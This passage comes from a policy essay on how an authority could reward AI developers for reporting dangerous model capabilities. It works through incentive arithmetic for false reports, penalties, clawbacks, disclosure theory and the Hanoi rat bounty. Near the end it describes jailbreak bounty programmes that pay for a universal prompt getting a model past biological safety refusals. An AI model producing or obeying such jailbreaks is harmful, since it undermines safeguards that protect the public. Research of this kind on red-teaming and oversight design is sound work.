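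Suppose there is no reward, the full restriction lasts 180 days, and gains and losses build up evenly over that time. A developer gains 130 from its rivals' restriction and loses 100 from its own, so a successful lie earns it 30. The chance of being caught is one half, and the penalty is 40. If the restriction starts only after the review, the developer expects to lose 5 by lying. If a provisional restriction starts immediately and runs for 90 days before the review exposes the lie, the developer expects to gain 2.5. Lying has a positive expected payoff once the provisional restriction runs for more than 60 days.

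If the deadline is short, rivals that want the restriction to end could delay handing over their models for testing, so the authority should be able to extend the restriction for any company that causes a delay. Biological tests may also need a longer deadline than cyber tests. The authority could begin with a narrow restriction, such as blocking certain requests to the model, and stop sales or training only after testers confirm the finding.

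### Paying after confirmation

The authority should also wait for confirmation before paying the reward. If it paid at once and never asked for the money back, a liar would keep the reward even after being caught. In the main example, this would lower the ceiling from 80 to 40. An honest developer needs at least 50, so no reward would work.

Waiting for the reward is unlikely to discourage large developers, which can afford to go without it for a few months. A small company might need the money sooner, so the authority could pay part of the reward when it confirms the report and the rest a year later, when it would know more about whether the danger was real.

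The authority could claw back a reward if new evidence overturned the finding after payment. Developers would need to believe that officials would do this even if it embarrassed the authority. Marvão similarly argues that leniency for cartel members should be truly conditional, so that companies expect to lose it if they stop cooperating.

Clawback works well for money but badly for some other rewards. The authority can cancel an unused voucher, but it cannot take back 60 days of exclusive sales. It could charge the developer for the earnings from those sales, though they would probably argue about the amount. This is a good reason to choose rewards that the authority can value and reverse.

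### Penalties for lies but not mistakes

A developer that returns a reward after an honest mistake loses only something it should not have received. An additional penalty could deter developers from reporting results they are unsure of.

Suppose the authority fines every developer whose finding it cannot confirm. An honest developer thinks there is a chance h that testers will confirm its finding. If they do, it comes out R − 50 ahead of staying silent, using the earlier minimum of 50. If they don't, it pays the penalty F. It should report only if

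R ≥ 50 + F(1 − h) ÷ h.

With a penalty of 40, a developer that is 70% sure needs a reward of about 67. One that is 50% sure needs 90, which is above the ceiling of 80. The authority could not offer that developer enough to report without also making lies profitable, even though a government would want to know about a 50% chance that a model can help build a weapon.

Penalties should therefore apply only to developers that knew their report was false or deliberately hid evidence against it. This protects developers that were honestly unsure, but it also helps liars, because the authority has to prove what they knew. If it can prove this for half of the lies it catches, the ceiling in the main example falls from 80 to 60. Doubling the penalty to 80 would bring the ceiling back to 80. So the penalty for lying should probably be high, as long as lying is defined narrowly.

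The authority can make lies easier to prove by requiring developers to keep complete test records. A report should list every relevant test, including those the model failed, and state how sure the developer is. Deliberately leaving out a failed test would count as a lie, but saying "we think this is 50% likely" and being wrong would not.

A developer could try to protect itself by calling every finding 50% likely. The authority could compare the developer's estimates with the results over time, since about half of such findings should hold up. But a company that reports one finding a year would take a long time to build a useful record. Until then, its internal messages and the evaluators' notes would be better evidence of what it believed.

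## Would a reward change what developers test and build?

A developer decides what kind of model to build and how thoroughly to test it before there is anything to report. A duty to report bad results can discourage testing, and a reward for the first developer to report a dangerous capability might correct this. But the same reward could also encourage developers to build models with dangerous capabilities.

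### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied sellers who can test their product's quality more easily than buyers can. They found, paradoxically, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

The reason is how buyers interpret silence. If disclosure is voluntary and testing costs nothing, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested its product and is hiding a bad result. Sellers with good results disclose them to avoid this suspicion, then sellers with fairly good results do the same, until nearly everyone has disclosed. If the law punishes sellers for hiding results, buyers can believe that a silent seller hasn't tested.

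Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, looked at the more realistic case in which testing costs money. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that gets a bad result can keep quiet, and buyers can't tell it apart from companies that never tested. A mandatory rule would force it to reveal the result and lose sales. A test is therefore worth more to a company when disclosure is voluntary, so more companies pay for one.

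Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for the public. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers everything companies know, but companies test less and so know less. In one version of the model, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth only half as much to the company as to society, so some companies skip tests that would have been worth the cost. More testing is not always better, though, because voluntary disclosure can make people spend too much on acquiring information, as Shavell (1994) found in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*. Shavell favoured mandatory disclosure for sellers.

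The case for voluntary disclosure is weaker for dangerous AI capabilities. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, its advantage is that companies discover and publish more good news, but an AI authority mainly wants the bad news. Customers also have less reason to avoid a developer that hasn't tested its models. People who take a drug suffer its side effects themselves, but most victims of a weapon built with an AI model's help would not be the developer's customers.

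A legal duty to disclose safety-test results could still discourage some AI developers from testing rigorously. Kolt and colleagues warn of this possibility, though they do not claim to have observed it.

### How a reward could restore the incentive

Suppose a test costs a developer 5 and has a 10% chance of revealing a dangerous capability. Such a finding would lead to a restriction that costs the developer 100. Testing is also worth 8 to the developer whatever the result, because it uncovers ordinary faults and reassures customers. For now, assume that no rival will report the same danger and that a developer with a duty to report always does so.

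| Rule | Expected gain from testing | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 8 − 5 = 3 | Tests, but hides a dangerous result |
| Duty to report | 8 − 5 − 10% × 100 = −7 | Doesn't test |
| Duty to report, with a reward of 80 | 8 − 5 − 10% × (100 − 80) = 1 | Tests and reports |

Let t be the cost of the test, u its other benefits, d the chance of a dangerous result, c the cost of the restriction and q the chance that a rival would find and report the same danger anyway. If the developer can count on being first, a reward R makes testing worthwhile when

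R ≥ (1 − q)c − (u − t) ÷ d.

With no rival, the reward must be at least 70. If q is 50%, it only has to be 20, because the developer may face the restriction even if it doesn't test.

The reward has to be much larger if testing has no other benefits (u = 0). With no rival, it must reach 150, or 600 if the chance of a dangerous result is only 1%. A developer that found a dangerous capability would then be far better off than one that found nothing. The authority could instead pay the test's cost of 5 and offer a reward of 100 for a dangerous result. Paying only for tests would be simpler, but developers could collect the money by running easy ones.

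### When the reward makes little difference

If the law requires a thorough test and officials can check that the developer ran it properly, the developer must test with or without a reward. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would not reduce testing if the government could regulate testing perfectly.

Regulators usually specify only part of what a company could test. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. An AI developer could similarly run the required test without trying very hard to get the model's best performance.

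Suppose the required test finds a dangerous capability 4% of the time, while a thorough test costs 4 more and finds one 10% of the time. If a finding costs the developer 100 and customers cannot tell which test it used, the thorough test costs it an extra 10 on average (4 for the test plus 6% of 100). A reward of 80 reduces this to 5.2, but the developer still does better with the required test. An authority that wants thorough tests would probably have to let outsiders design and run them.

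American rules leave developers a lot of freedom in how they test. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that even the 2023 executive order, while in force, did not require companies to run specific evaluations. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework describing how they assess risks but does not directly require outside evaluation, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

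A reward may also be unnecessary to encourage testing if a developer expects to get away with hiding its results. A duty to report that the authority cannot enforce does not discourage testing, but it doesn't produce reports either. Polinsky and Shavell assume instead that the state can find out what a company knows at least some of the time, for example through subpoenas and sworn testimony.

Strict liability removes the problem in Polinsky and Shavell's basic model. Under this rule, a company pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers expect compensation, so bad news does not deter them, and the company still wants to test because it must pay for any harm. This would help less with AI, since the developer would still fear the restriction and might be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

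Many developers would test for hacking skills anyway, because customers value the same skills for defence. They have less commercial reason to test for biological dangers, so a reward might matter more there.

### Records and outside assessors

An authority can also make it harder for developers to remain ignorant of dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies tend to suppress documentation of dangers unless the law requires them to keep it and outsiders examine it. If a developer had to record which tests it ran and which it skipped, a court could later ask why it had skipped an obvious one.

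Another approach is to limit what outside assessors can publish, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests may make developers more willing to host them. In one version, a developer could block publication of the findings, but the public would still learn the assessment's purpose and dates.

Blocking the assessors' report might protect the developer less than it expects. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one that never tested. But if people know that assessors looked for biological capabilities and the developer then blocked their report, they may assume the assessors found some. Confidential reports to the authority would avoid some of this pressure while still giving officials the result.

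### The Hanoi rat bounty

A reward for finding a dangerous capability could lead developers to test more. But the first developer to find a capability is often the first to have built a model with it, so the reward could also encourage developers to race to build such models, as scientists race for credit.

A bounty on rats in colonial Vietnam shows how badly this kind of reward can go wrong. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi feared that rats would bring bubonic plague from southern China. Rats had moved into the city's new sewers, and some had come up through the toilets in French homes. The authorities offered a bounty for each dead rat but accepted just the tail as proof, because they did not want thousands of corpses at city hall.

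The historian Michael Vann reconstructed the story from colonial archives and told it to Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. The records showed a few hundred dead rats a day at first and later more than 20,000 in a single day. After about three months, the authorities discovered that people were farming rats, cutting off their tails and releasing them to breed. Smugglers were also bringing rats to Hanoi from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region. In Gilbert's *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018), Vann said that the first clue was live rats with no tails, seen just outside the city. Investigators then found the farms in suburban villages.

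Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902* reports that the bounty was one cent a tail. It says hired catchers set the daily record of 20,114 rats on 12 June, before the authorities opened the bounty to everyone. Vann told Saigoneer that the spending was increasing the number of rats. The files he describes counted only dead rats, so it is easier to establish that people farmed rats than to measure any increase in the rat population.

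### Would anyone farm dangerous capabilities?

Rats were cheap to breed, since a pair can have 35 to 70 offspring a year and a farmer could sell a tail from each. A frontier model costs far more than any plausible reward. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) cites plans by leading developers to spend tens of billions of dollars on training more powerful models. A reward of $100 million would be 1% of a $10 billion project, and only the first developer to report would get it. Such a reward is very unlikely to persuade a company to train a model it would not have trained anyway.

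The danger is greater when a developer already has a model and can cheaply add one more skill. The developer might, for instance, train the model further in virology or hacking so that it meets the threshold for a reward. Suppose the skill would bring in sales worth 50 but also lead to a restriction costing 100. Adding it would leave the developer 50 worse off without a reward, but 30 better off with a reward of 80.

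This example assumes that the developer would report the skill, or get caught, even without a reward. If it could hide the skill instead, it might add it anyway and keep the 50. In that case, the reward would get the skill reported without having caused the developer to build it. An authority therefore needs to know whether its restrictions currently discourage developers from building dangerous skills or only from reporting them.

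Developers could also split one capability into several findings to collect several rewards. They might file separate reports on finding software flaws, writing exploits and moving through a network after a break-in. The authority could prevent this by treating these skills as parts of one capability and paying once.

Hanoi's authorities also paid for evidence that a rat had died without checking that it had. The equivalent mistake for AI would be to pay for a test result while the dangerous model stayed in use. The authority should hold back at least part of the reward until the developer has contained the model or installed safeguards that outsiders have checked.

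### Keeping the reward below the loss

The simplest protection is to keep the reward below what the restriction costs the developer. A developer that finds a danger is then never better off than if its model had been safe. In Spagnolo's work on cartels, a firm that reported could profit at its partners' expense, but an AI developer that profited from reporting would have a reason to make its next model dangerous too.

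In the testing example, a reward between 70 and 80 would pay for the test while staying below the developer's loss of 100 from the restriction and within the ceiling that false reports set in the earlier example. But a company that would lose only 20 from the restriction would gain a net 60 from a reward of 80. The authority could cap the reward at a share of each developer's own loss, though it would have to estimate that loss.

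This limit would not remove the incentive completely. The developer that added a skill worth 50 did so for a reward of 80, even though the restriction cost 100. The authority could check training records and refuse to reward a capability that the developer had deliberately trained into the model. Checking would be fairly easy for a model trained on a special set of virology problems, but harder for hacking, because ordinary training in programming also improves hacking skill.

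### Paying outside testers

Outside testers cannot win a race to build a capability, because they do not build the models, but some already compete for rewards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets the model to answer all five of the programme's biological safety questions without triggering moderation. Partial successes could earn smaller awards. In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000.

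These bounties mostly test safeguards. A successful jailbreak shows that someone can get around a model's refusals, but the authority also needs to know whether the model's answers would help someone build a weapon. OpenAI also limits access by choosing testers from applicants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. *FLARE-AI* (2026) reports that other AI bounty programmes are invite-only or exclude important flaws.

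A government could run its own bounty and receive the reports directly, so that a developer could not suppress them. It could pay 2,000 prizes of $50,000 for the price of one $100 million reward to a developer. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommends that developers also set up clear procedures for receiving reports from independent researchers. Before the public heard about the danger, a government coordinator would pass important reports to the agencies and companies that could act on them.

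The main weakness, as with reports from rivals, is that outsiders cannot test a model kept for internal use. An employee could pass a secret finding to a friend outside and share the prize, but the authority might welcome that report if the danger was real.

An authority could also reward developers for reporting dangerous capabilities in their own released models. These capabilities would already exist, so the reward would give developers less reason to race to build them. But if only released models qualified, a developer might postpone its tests until after release. The authority could avoid this by covering only models released before it announced the scheme, or by requiring proof that the developer had tested thoroughly before release.

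### Paying for early warning

The authority could instead reward developers for reporting early signs of a dangerous capability. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that a project must report and those that would trigger a pause. For example, a developer might have to report a model that completed four steps of a ten-step simulated attack, while the pause would begin at eight.

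A developer loses less by reporting early, because it may still have time to change the model or add safeguards. Suppose the early sign appears in 20% of tests, and a restriction follows in a quarter of those cases. With the other numbers from the testing example, the developer expects to lose 5 from restrictions and gain 3 from testing. A reward of only 10 for each early report would make up the difference.

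*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that capabilities can emerge abruptly, so a model might pass both thresholds between one test and the next.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) offers some hope, from experiments on small models, of predicting when an ability will appear. The method looks for a change inside the model that normally comes before a particular ability. Across 80 training runs, the ability appeared about 1.19 times as far into training as the change did, so a change on day 84 would point to the ability appearing on about day 100. The method raised no false alarms in 33 cases designed to test for them, although a simpler version of the signal failed in all ten cases of one kind.

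The researchers had to know in advance which internal change to look for, and they have not shown that the method works on frontier models. Nobody could yet use it to promise two weeks' notice before a model becomes useful to someone building a weapon.

Paying for predictions also gives developers bad incentives. If the authority pays as soon as a developer gives a warning, developers can warn about everything. If it pays only when the capability arrives, a developer that has warned of it has a reason to finish building it. The authority should therefore pay for evidence that testers can check at the time of the warning, such as the four completed steps, and let the developer keep the money if it changes course and the capability never appears.
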